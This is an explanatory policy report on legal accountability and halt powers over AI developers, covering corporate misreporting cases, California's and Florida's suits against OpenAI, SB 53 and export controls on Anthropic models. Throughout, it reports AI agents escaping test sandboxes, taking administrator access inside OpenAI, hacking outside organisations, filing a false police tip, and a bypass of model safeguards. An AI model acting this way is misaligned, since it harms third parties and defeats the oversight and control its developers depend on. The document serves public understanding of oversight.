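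The written evidence was much easier to judge. Federal rules required Cruise to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, and its reports left out the dragging. Anyone with both the report and the video could see the omission. Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to the agency and $112,500 to California's utilities commission, which also licenses driverless taxis. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation. It paid another $500,000 under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge but drop it if the company keeps to the agreed terms.

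These payments total about $2.1 million, while General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more than the payments did. Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country within days, and its chief executive resigned in November 2023. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business a year later. It blamed cost and competition, so the false account was probably only one of the causes.

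### A weapons scanner, a hospital tool and two investment advisers

Evolv Technologies sells walk-through scanners that use AI to look for weapons. It told schools that the scanners would detect weapons and ignore harmless belongings. In October 2022 a student got a seven-inch knife past one of them and stabbed another student. According to the FTC, the school then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and half of its alarms were false. Catching more knives meant flagging more harmless items such as laptops, so the scanner could not do both things Evolv had promised.

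The BBC had earlier obtained a private test report in which Evolv's scanner missed large knives in 42 percent of 24 walk-throughs. The published version left that figure out. Evolv settled with the FTC in November 2024 without admitting wrongdoing. The order bars the company from misrepresenting what its scanners can do. It also let some schools cancel their contracts, but imposed no fine.

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, where a hallucination is something the AI made up. The Texas attorney general alleged that its figures were likely inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals. Under a settlement in September 2024, Pieces paid no fine but agreed that for five years it would either explain how it defines and calculates such figures or have an independent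 auditor support them. Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its number.

A rate that low takes a lot of evidence to support. If reviewers check n summaries at random and find no severe errors, they can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. To support a claim of fewer than 1 in 100,000, they would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. An investigator can therefore challenge the claim by asking how many summaries the company checked, even before looking for mistakes. The definition of "severe" also matters, because a company can lower its rate by classing fewer errors as severe.

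In March 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) imposed its first penalties for "AI washing", or exaggerating the use of AI. Two investment advisers paid a combined $400,000 without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. Delphia, which paid $225,000, had claimed that its AI used clients' data to predict which companies would succeed, but the SEC found that it had no such system. Global Predictions, which paid $175,000, had called itself the first regulated AI financial advisor and could not support the claim.

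These two cases concerned claims about capability, not safety, but the SEC's method would work for either. Its examiners can inspect a registered adviser's records without waiting for a complaint. When they questioned Delphia in 2021, the firm conceded that it had not used client data as claimed, but it kept making false statements until 2023.

Of these five companies, only Cruise admitted making a false statement. The others settled, so no court tested the evidence against them. Their cases also did not address how to judge a claim about what a model might do in future, which is the hardest question about frontier models.

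### California's suit against OpenAI

California's suit against OpenAI, dated November 16, 2026, is the first by a state over cyberattacks by AI agents, according to Reuters. One of its two claims is that OpenAI misled people about how it tests its models. The California Attorney General alleges that the company promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments, robust monitoring, and sandboxes strong enough to stop a model from breaking out. He alleges that these assurances were misleading because OpenAI broke its own internal policies and deliberately removed safeguards from models under test. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped.

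The promise of constant oversight seems the easiest to disprove, since OpenAI itself says it learned of the attack from the victim. But the company could reply that it did monitor its agents and the monitoring failed. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that testing groups such as the nonprofit METR told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models under test. If OpenAI did the same, a court may have to decide whether "constant oversight" would lead a reasonable reader to think that people were watching.

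California Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of "80 known incidents". OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The state points to an intrusion into an Australian government health statistics portal in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack. It also describes a swarm of experimental agents that gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

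The state says that OpenAI and outsiders identified the similar attacks on other organizations only after July. These attacks are therefore better evidence of poor monitoring than of a deliberate lie, because a company cannot knowingly conceal an intrusion it has not noticed. But under the Unfair Competition Law, California does not have to prove a lie, only that a statement is likely to deceive the public.

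California's second claim is public nuisance. The state argues that unsafe testing threatens a considerable number of people and that the potential harm outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK. This claim does not depend on what OpenAI said, so the state could win on it even if a judge dismissed all of the company's assurances as sales talk.

California wants a court to make OpenAI monitor its models and test them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. The state also wants the company to pay penalties and give up any profit from the alleged misconduct. That profit would be hard to calculate, because an experimental model usually earns nothing during testing.

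OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This may help the company argue that nobody yet knows how to contain such agents reliably. It is a weaker defense against the deception claim, because a rival's failures do not make OpenAI's assurances true. If the whole industry knew that containment was unreliable, OpenAI had more reason to disclose this.

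The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated. Bonta's office announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on September 29, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the office several times. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can give many briefings without handing over the records needed to check what it said.

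A lawsuit gives the state another way to get those records. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow cautions that the public may never see that account if the parties settle before trial.

Much of the evidence so far comes from OpenAI itself, including the count of 80. Bonta also cites a research report in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise, according to the Associated Press. This gives developers an incentive not to count their losses of control, because a developer that had never done so would have given the state less to quote. OpenAI published a new framework for disclosing incidents on September 16 and promised to err on the side of transparency, according to Reuters. If California's account of the subpoenas is right, the company was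 already falling short of that promise in its dealings with the state.

### Why SB 53 did not cover the attack

California did not bring either of its claims under SB 53. The title page of the complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute, and the introduction does not mention SB 53. SB 53 could still come into the case indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" business practices, which lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other statutes.

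*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials had already concluded that the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, and the damage from the attack was far below the threshold for a catastrophe.

The law's provision on models that deceive their developers covers deception that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it, even if it causes no injury. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test of their hacking skills. Lawyers could argue about whether a hacking test is designed to elicit deception and whether the exception for tests still applies once the agents have left the test environment.

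OpenAI disclosed the attack although SB 53 did not require it to. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company asked the state to extend the law to models in training or evaluation. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, and Constantin describes it as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts that had not triggered the law either.

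OpenAI's proposal would close part of the gap by having developers monitor for conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That would cover an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, but probably not an agent that took over OpenAI's own systems, since OpenAI is not a third party. It would probably also miss an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police, because sending a tip does not require breaking into anything.

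Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed the earlier one, S.B. 1047. It would have given developers 72 hours to report certain incidents that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own without a user's request. The Hugging Face attack could well have met that definition.

The gap in SB 53 mainly affects incident reports. The law's ban on false statements has no injury threshold, so California could have tried to use it against OpenAI's claims about secure testing. But the state would have had to show that those claims concerned catastrophic risk and defeat any good-faith defense, neither of which the Unfair Competition Law requires.

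### The Midas Project's complaint

The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came much earlier and involved no accident. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had treated the model as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its own safety framework. The group read the framework as requiring extra safeguards at that level, in case the model acted against its developer's intentions, and said OpenAI had released the model without them.

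OpenAI said the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work on its own for long periods. It told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53." The dispute was therefore about how to interpret a framework that OpenAI had written and could change.

The Midas Project, an outside group, could make this complaint without inside information because mandatory disclosure had made both the framework and the model's safety report public. But it cannot enforce the law itself. When the attorney general sued OpenAI nine months later, the suit concerned a different matter and relied on older laws.

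### Florida, the other states and the federal inquiry

In a complaint of more than 80 pages with ten claims, Florida accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as reliable and child-friendly while knowing it was unsafe, according to PPC Land. The alleged harms include suicide, mass shootings and financial fraud. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is also a defendant. The state wants a court to stop model development as well as the alleged deception.

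"Child-friendly" is a vaguer claim than an error rate, so Florida needs evidence of what OpenAI knew when it made the claim. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI and Altman ignored safety warnings from inside and outside the company. A warning from OpenAI's own staff that contradicts the marketing would make Florida's case much stronger than evidence only that some children came to harm.

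The wording of the two complaints indicates how much the states still have to prove. The Florida Attorney General claims personal knowledge of OpenAI's public statements but makes its other allegations on "information and belief", the usual legal phrase for facts a plaintiff believes but cannot yet vouch for directly. California alleges all of its facts on that basis. OpenAI's statements are public, but the company holds most of the evidence about whether they were true.

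A bipartisan group of eight states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others, according to Reuters. The states also allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged paranoia, the Associated Press reports. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it. Like Florida's, these suits concern a product already on sale, so they could succeed without settling anything about how developers test unreleased models.

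The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by four advocacy groups, extends the Hugging Face issue beyond OpenAI by also naming Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies that develop AI. The groups allege that agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. They are using the same California statute as Bonta, but as private plaintiffs they must also show that they lost money or property because of the practice.

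Other authorities are still collecting evidence. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face incident, and the FTC has opened an industry-wide investigation that could take years, according to Myrow. Preservation is urgent because companies often delete old logs as a matter of routine, and a log may be the only record of what an agent did. The FTC had already sent OpenAI a 20-page demand in July 2023 for records about possible harm to consumers, including false statements ChatGPT had made about real people, but two years later it had announced no case as a result.

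### Who found out, and how insiders can report

Regulators seldom discovered these problems on their own. The DMV heard about the dragging from another agency, and Evolv's scanner drew wide attention after reporters and a stabbing exposed its weaknesses. Hugging Face noticed its own intruders. According to Reuters, AI companies have often disclosed other breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers found them. Outsiders also uncovered Volkswagen's diesel fraud by measuring exhaust on the road. The exception is Delphia, whose records the SEC had a right to inspect.

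Insiders may know that a claim is false much earlier. Cruise's staff knew about the dragging before they met the DMV, so one call from an employee could have corrected the company's account that day. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

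These protections would not cover everyone who might learn of a problem like OpenAI's. They exclude engineers outside the safety team, as well as safety employees who report an intrusion that neither violated SB 53 nor posed a catastrophic danger. Both groups can use California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who tell the authorities about suspected violations of any state or federal law, including laws against hacking. Neither that law nor SB 53 gives employees a general right to take confidential material to a newspaper.

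New York's labor law protects current and former employees, and many contractors, who answer the state attorney general's call for complaints. It covers reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety even if no law has been broken. But it may not protect people who work in San Francisco, where many of the relevant employees are. Bonta's office is also asking anyone with information relevant to the OpenAI case to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times.

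Legal protection may not be enough to persuade an employee with a lot of money at stake to speak up. Until 2024, departing OpenAI employees could lose their vested equity under the company's exit agreements if they criticized it. OpenAI dropped those terms after they became public and said it had never taken anyone's equity. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million, while SB 53 offers no reward.

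A tip also has to lead to evidence. Bonta's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warn of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. Their warning helps explain why the case matters, but it is an opinion about the future and does not prove that a particular assurance was false. An employee who can tell investigators which log to request and when somebody read it is more useful in court.

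### From warning to consequence

The time between a warning and the first sanction varied from days to years.

| Case | Warning | First sanction or order | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | DMV received the longer video, October 13, 2023 | Permits suspended, October 24, 2023 | 11 days |
| Evolv | School stabbing, October 2022 | FTC settlement, November 2024 | About 25 months |
| Delphia | SEC examination, July 2021 | SEC penalty, March 2024 | About 32 months |
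| OpenAI | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, July 16, 2026 | None by early December 2026 | More than 4 months so far |

Four months is not slow by these standards, and California sued only seven weeks after serving its September subpoena. But OpenAI does not have to change anything in response to a complaint unless a judge orders it to, and a full trial could be years away. The settlement with Evolv took 25 months. A frontier developer may replace its leading model several times in that period, so the court might be judging tests of a model that nobody uses any more.

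The DMV acted in 11 days partly because the evidence was clear, but the criminal case against Cruise rested largely on the same video and took another year. The DMV was faster because it could suspend Cruise's permits immediately, without going to court first. Cruise needed those permits to put driverless cars on the road, whereas frontier developers don't need a comparable permit.

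## What a power to halt is and who holds one over AI

A halt authority is a legal power to force a developer to stop training, using or releasing a model. If a frontier developer has no permit that can be suspended, an official who wants to stop it has to find the power in some other law. In 2026, American officials tried consumer law, export controls and persuasion.

### Six questions about a halt

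Laws that let officials "stop" a model can differ in almost everything else. Six questions bring out the differences:

1. What can the authority stop? A developer trains a model, uses it inside the company, releases it and goes on selling it, and a power over one of these activities may not reach the others.
2. What triggers a halt? It might be a broken rule, a failed test, an accident, or an official's opinion that the model is dangerous.
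3. Who has to prove what? Either the authority shows that the model is dangerous or the developer shows that it is safe.
4. How fast does the order take effect?
5. Who decides, and who can overrule them?
6. What ends the halt?

The scope of a power to halt matters more for AI than for most products, because a model can do damage before anyone sells it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on models still under test, so a power to halt only sales would not have stopped them.

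The burden of proof can determine whether a power to halt is usable. Suppose a halt costs $900 million and would prevent a disaster costing $500 billion. On average, the halt is worth ordering once the chance of the disaster exceeds 0.9/500, or about 0.18 percent. An authority that must show the disaster is more likely than not has to wait until the chance passes 50 percent, nearly 280 times higher. Legislators can avoid this by making the developer show the model is safe, or by letting the authority act on something easier to prove, such as a skipped test.

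An interim order takes effect at once and lasts until a court or agency has heard the facts in full. It is fast because nobody has tested the evidence yet, so it will sometimes be wrong. A prompt hearing and a clear statement of what the developer must fix limit the damage from a mistaken order.

### Pauses, off-switches, injunctions and informal pressure

A company's own pause can stop the same activity as a halt order, but the company decides when to start and end it.

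A technical off-switch is a means of stopping a model, such as a command that shuts down every server running it. It does not determine who must use it or when. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) counts an "AI Kill Switch Act" among more than 1,800 AI bills in 46 state legislatures. But a switch would probably not have helped Hugging Face much, because OpenAI did not know it had anything to switch off. Models whose weights anyone can download present the reverse problem. An authority can order the developer to withdraw such a model, but the copies will keep running.

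A court injunction binds the company, and a judge can issue a temporary one within days. But somebody must sue first, and the judge usually has to find that the company probably broke a law. If no law forbids releasing a dangerous model, the judge may have nothing to enforce. Public nuisance, California's second claim against OpenAI, comes closest to an exception because it concerns the danger itself.

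With informal pressure, an official asks a company to halt, and the company complies because the official could hurt it in some other way. This can work within hours, but the company has no formal order to appeal, and no reasons are published for the public to read.

### The EU's power to withdraw a model

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Although the Act calls this a request, the Commission can fine a provider that refuses as heavily as one that breaks the Act's rules. In theory, a company could refuse and pay the fine if the model earned more than the fine.

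Under Article 93, any measure must be "necessary and appropriate", which is a loose test. The Commission can request safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, but the article does not set that condition for a withdrawal. A court would probably expect similar evidence anyway, since EU law requires official measures to be proportionate.

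The procedure is slower than suspending a permit. The AI Office can first collect documents, evaluate the model and open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The provider normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure. In an emergency the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The provider can also challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but suing does not automatically suspend it. Article 93 sets no test for when a withdrawn model may return.

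It is doubtful whether this power covers a model that the company never placed on the market. Restricting, withdrawing and recalling apply to products that are on sale or about to be. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Its preamble adds that the duties on models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

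An agent that breaks into a European company's servers and copies personal data has affected people's rights, so under those two conditions the developer could hardly call its use purely internal. The Commission official who said the Act applies once a model leaves its test environment may have had something like this in mind. But even if the courts accept that reading, the Commission could use the power only after an escape, not to stop a reckless test in advance.

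### Unsafe-release clauses in California and New York

California's vetoed S.B. 1047 came closer to creating a power to halt AI than any AI safety law that an American state has since put into effect. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy under the developer's control. The bill also banned releasing a model, or using it inside the company for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, if this created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Examples of critical harm were mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction.

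The bill therefore covered internal use, which the EU's power mostly does not. But the state would have had to prove "unreasonable risk", which is hard to do for a kind of accident that has never happened. Judges apply similar language in negligence cases every day, but in those cases they can look back at an injury and ask what went wrong.

New York's legislature passed a shorter version in 2025. As passed, the RAISE Act barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendment removed the ban before the law took effect. The laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers only to publish, to report, and to follow their own frameworks. A developer may therefore release a dangerous model without breaking any of the three laws if its framework permits the release and it describes the danger honestly.

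Attorneys general can still ask for injunctions under older statutes. New York's attorney general, for example, can seek one against a business that repeatedly breaks the law. But the remedy has to fit the breach, so if a developer fails to file a report, a judge will probably order it to file the report rather than to stop selling the model.

### Florida's request to stop new OpenAI models

Florida has asked a court for a much broader order. On September 28, 2026, Attorney General James Uthmeier filed a motion for a temporary injunction in the Highlands County circuit court, in the suit accusing OpenAI of deceptive marketing. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, Uthmeier asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent third-party safeguards and approval. He also asked it to keep ChatGPT from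 minors in Florida, restrict the collection of young children's data, and stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to hold users' attention.

The state argues that OpenAI has practically agreed to this. A week earlier, Sam Altman had told the UN Security Council that the company should not train models unless it could make an extremely strong case that people could control them. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) quotes the motion: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." The argument is clever, but it is not a legal ground for an injunction. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that safety policy should cover the entire industry, "not just one company".

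Florida says it needs to show only a "clear legal right" to the order, through likely success at trial, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI*. The request about minors is stronger under that test than the request about new models. Florida's main complaint is that OpenAI misled families about ChatGPT, which directly supports an order to stop misleading them but not an order to stop developing other models. The motion relies for the latter on what OpenAI's agents did elsewhere, including the Hugging Face attack, an attack on the software service RubyGems and attempts to hack US government websites.

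The other obstacle is that a Florida court has limited power outside the state. The consumer statute that Florida cites provides for injunctions "effective throughout the state", and OpenAI can train its models outside Florida. Courts can sometimes order a company before them to change what it does elsewhere, but the US Constitution limits how far one state may regulate business conducted wholly in another. A Florida judge could fairly easily bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to teenagers in Miami, but would have much more trouble stopping a training run in another state.

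OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). A month after the motion, Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* described the request but reported no ruling. If a judge grants the request, someone will also have to choose the independent third party, since no public body in Florida now has the job of approving AI models.

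### OpenAI's safety committee

Two other states, California and Delaware, obtained a power to halt OpenAI's releases without going to court, but a committee of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation holds it. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by the foundation. The two states' attorneys general, who oversee the foundation, agreed not to oppose the change in return for a list of commitments. Under one of these, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, up to and including halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.

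On paper this is a strong power, because the committee can use it without proving a danger to anyone, waiting for an accident or giving ten days' notice. However, the commitment refers to releases. The committee also oversees development, but the text does not expressly authorize it to stop training.

The committee's weakness is that it consists of directors of the OpenAI foundation, which owns a large stake in the business. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, has some distance because he does not sit on the board of the business. Neither attorney general has a vote; their role is to make sure OpenAI keeps the committee and its powers. The power to halt therefore remains the company's own, though the two states have made it harder to abolish.

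Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for delays, but would not say whether it had ever stopped a release. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in 2026, said in September that the company was not on track to bring the risk of losing control down to an acceptable level, according to Tom's Hardware. If most of the committee agrees with him, it can already hold back the next model. Outsiders cannot know whether it has considered doing so.

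### Federal review before release

The federal government has no general power to block a model. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2 asks developers to give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before sharing those models with other trusted partners. The administration had considered 90 days, according to Mondaq. The order states that it does not authorize a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for new models. It gives government testers no means of stopping a release, even if they find something alarming.

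Companies may still find it hard to refuse, because refusing could invite other kinds of scrutiny, as Mondaq notes. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes the voluntary scheme as a possible foundation for more substantial oversight. The details are hard to judge from outside because the White House completed its testing framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

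A bill before the House would create a real halt authority. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release and again after substantial modifications. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying a model. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the agency would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, and a developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

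That deadline protects developers from an agency that never answers. It also means a staff shortage would let dangerous models through, and the shortages at the AI Office and in New York suggest this is a realistic worry. The reviews would come before deployment, so the bill seems not to restrict training.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming any licensing of new models, his Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two existing models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using them without a licence, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that it would have to disable both models for all customers. The company could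 not reliably tell which of its users were American. R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that customers sign up with little more than an email address and can easily disguise their location.

Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, in which it privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. Commerce has regularly used such letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found this one unprecedentedly broad.

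The legal basis is uncertain because using a model over the internet may not count as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A foreign engineer who copies the model's weights has surely received the technology, but it is less clear that a customer has, since the customer receives only answers to questions.

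Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that a model's answer is enough to count as an export. Commerce wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The rules also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, although a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce could reply that rivals can copy much of a model's ability by training on its answers (distillation). But distillation is also slow and partial, so it is hard to see why the rules would treat it more strictly than object code.

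Rozenshtein considers the order more defensible. The rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might be an export. That theory fits dangerous answers much better than it fits all answers given to foreigners. He also notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The House would have had little reason to do so if existing law already covered remote access.

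One of the rules the letter cited concerns military intelligence in a defined group of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the restriction covered foreigners from every country. The letter also cited a provision on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security, which looks like the better fit.

No court had ruled on any of this before the halt ended. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. The export statute also exempts Commerce's decisions from ordinary judicial review, so a challenger has to argue that the department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution.

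The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a partner trusted by both sides had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards and make a cyberweapon work. He said the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. It said the letter did not explain the concern and the company had received only verbal evidence. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, and neither has published enough for outsiders to decide between their accounts.

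There is still a case for acting before a hearing. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, notes that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model has both civilian and military uses. If the bypass was as serious as Sacks said, waiting for a hearing would have been a mistake. Anthropic's strongest reply was that if a single narrow bypass justifies a recall, officials could recall every model on the market. It believes no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to such bypasses.

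Commerce ended the order by letter, as it had imposed it. It first exempted a list of named organizations and their foreign staff from the controls on Mythos 5, according to Tech Policy Press. A June 30 letter then removed the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 18 days after it began, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributes the change to additional safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026), but that word is too vague for another developer to know what it would have to fix.

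The episode showed that the US government can take a frontier model off the market in an evening. But the power it used depends on who the customer is, not on how dangerous the model is. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have kept selling both models to Americans, including any who wanted to misuse them or pass their answers abroad. Its American staff could also have kept training a more powerful successor.

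### The Super Intelligence Force's demands

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, in a social media post on October 4, 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the Pentagon's technology chief and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), the group will recommend how agencies should respond to AI breaches and system failures, including under powers they already have. Its report is due by February 1, 2027.

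Clayton has nevertheless been giving instructions. After reports that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing, he said the government had told the company to help those affected, patch their systems and keep it from happening again. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, titled after his description of the government's role, reports that the task force is considering mandatory incident reports.

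A president can organize his officials this way, but the announcement gave them no new powers over private companies. The trade commission can investigate and sue, but the other three leaders' offices do not regulate AI developers. Clayton's demand therefore looks like informal pressure, which a company could lawfully have refused unless another law required the same repairs. He also rejected a general pause in advanced AI development in a September interview and said that existing consumer and product-liability laws can deal with the harms, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

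The pressure works because of what happened to Fable. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official on the Force, has said the government would probably use export controls again against a company that does not "cooperate", according to Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*. Cato, a libertarian think tank, objects that no statute defines when officials may use the controls this way or requires them to publish their reasons, so they could also punish a company for its politics. Anthropic has reason to worry about that, because the Pentagon had labeled it a supply-chain risk months before the export letter, and Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict rival models with comparable hacking ability.

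Anthropic does not oppose halt authority in principle. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "the government should have the power to block or deter deployment" of models that independent assessment finds unacceptably risky. He also called for protection against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. A careful procedure benefits developers because each added step gives them another chance to keep a model on sale. But published criteria would also help the public see when officials fail to act.

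### Pauses that a company can end

Of the powers in this table, only OpenAI's own has stopped the training of a frontier model.

| Power | What it can stop | Trigger | Who must prove what | Speed | Who decides | What ends the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Supply of a model on the EU market | A measure is "necessary and appropriate" | Commission must justify it | Ten working days or more, except in emergencies | European Commission | Commission decision |
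| Florida's motion (requested) | New models; ChatGPT for minors in Florida | Likely breach of state law | State must show likely success | When the judge rules | State judge | Third-party approval or the end of the case |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Releases | Committee's judgment | Nobody | At once | Foundation directors | Committee decision |
| American AI Security Act (proposed) | Releases | Every covered model | Developer must open the model to review | Before release, for up to 60 days | National Security Agency | Safeguards adopted or deadline missed |
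| Export-control letter | Foreign access to a named model | Officials' view of national security | Nobody in advance | Hours | Commerce Department | Another letter |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training, evaluation and tool use | Company's judgment | Nobody | At once | OpenAI | Company's confidence in new safeguards |

On September 25 OpenAI said it was still pausing all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. An agent in a training sandbox had reached a public chatbot through a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses. Tom's Hardware counts this as the company's second pause in less than three months. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI suspended part of its reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for success) for two weeks. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security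 efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These pauses are good evidence that developers will sometimes stop without an order. The developers acted quickly, and they paused training and internal testing, which the EU and state laws barely regulate. A regulator would have struggled to do as much in the same time.

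Both of OpenAI's pauses followed accidents. The company restarted after the first pause because it judged its safeguards good enough, and within weeks another agent had escaped its sandbox. The restart was not necessarily reckless, since the second failure may have had a different cause, but the failure shows that OpenAI's confidence was not a reliable guide to whether its sandboxes would contain its agents. OpenAI has said it will resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards in place", which again relies on its own judgment. Florida's motion would have a third party make that judgment instead, which is probably the motion's most useful idea.

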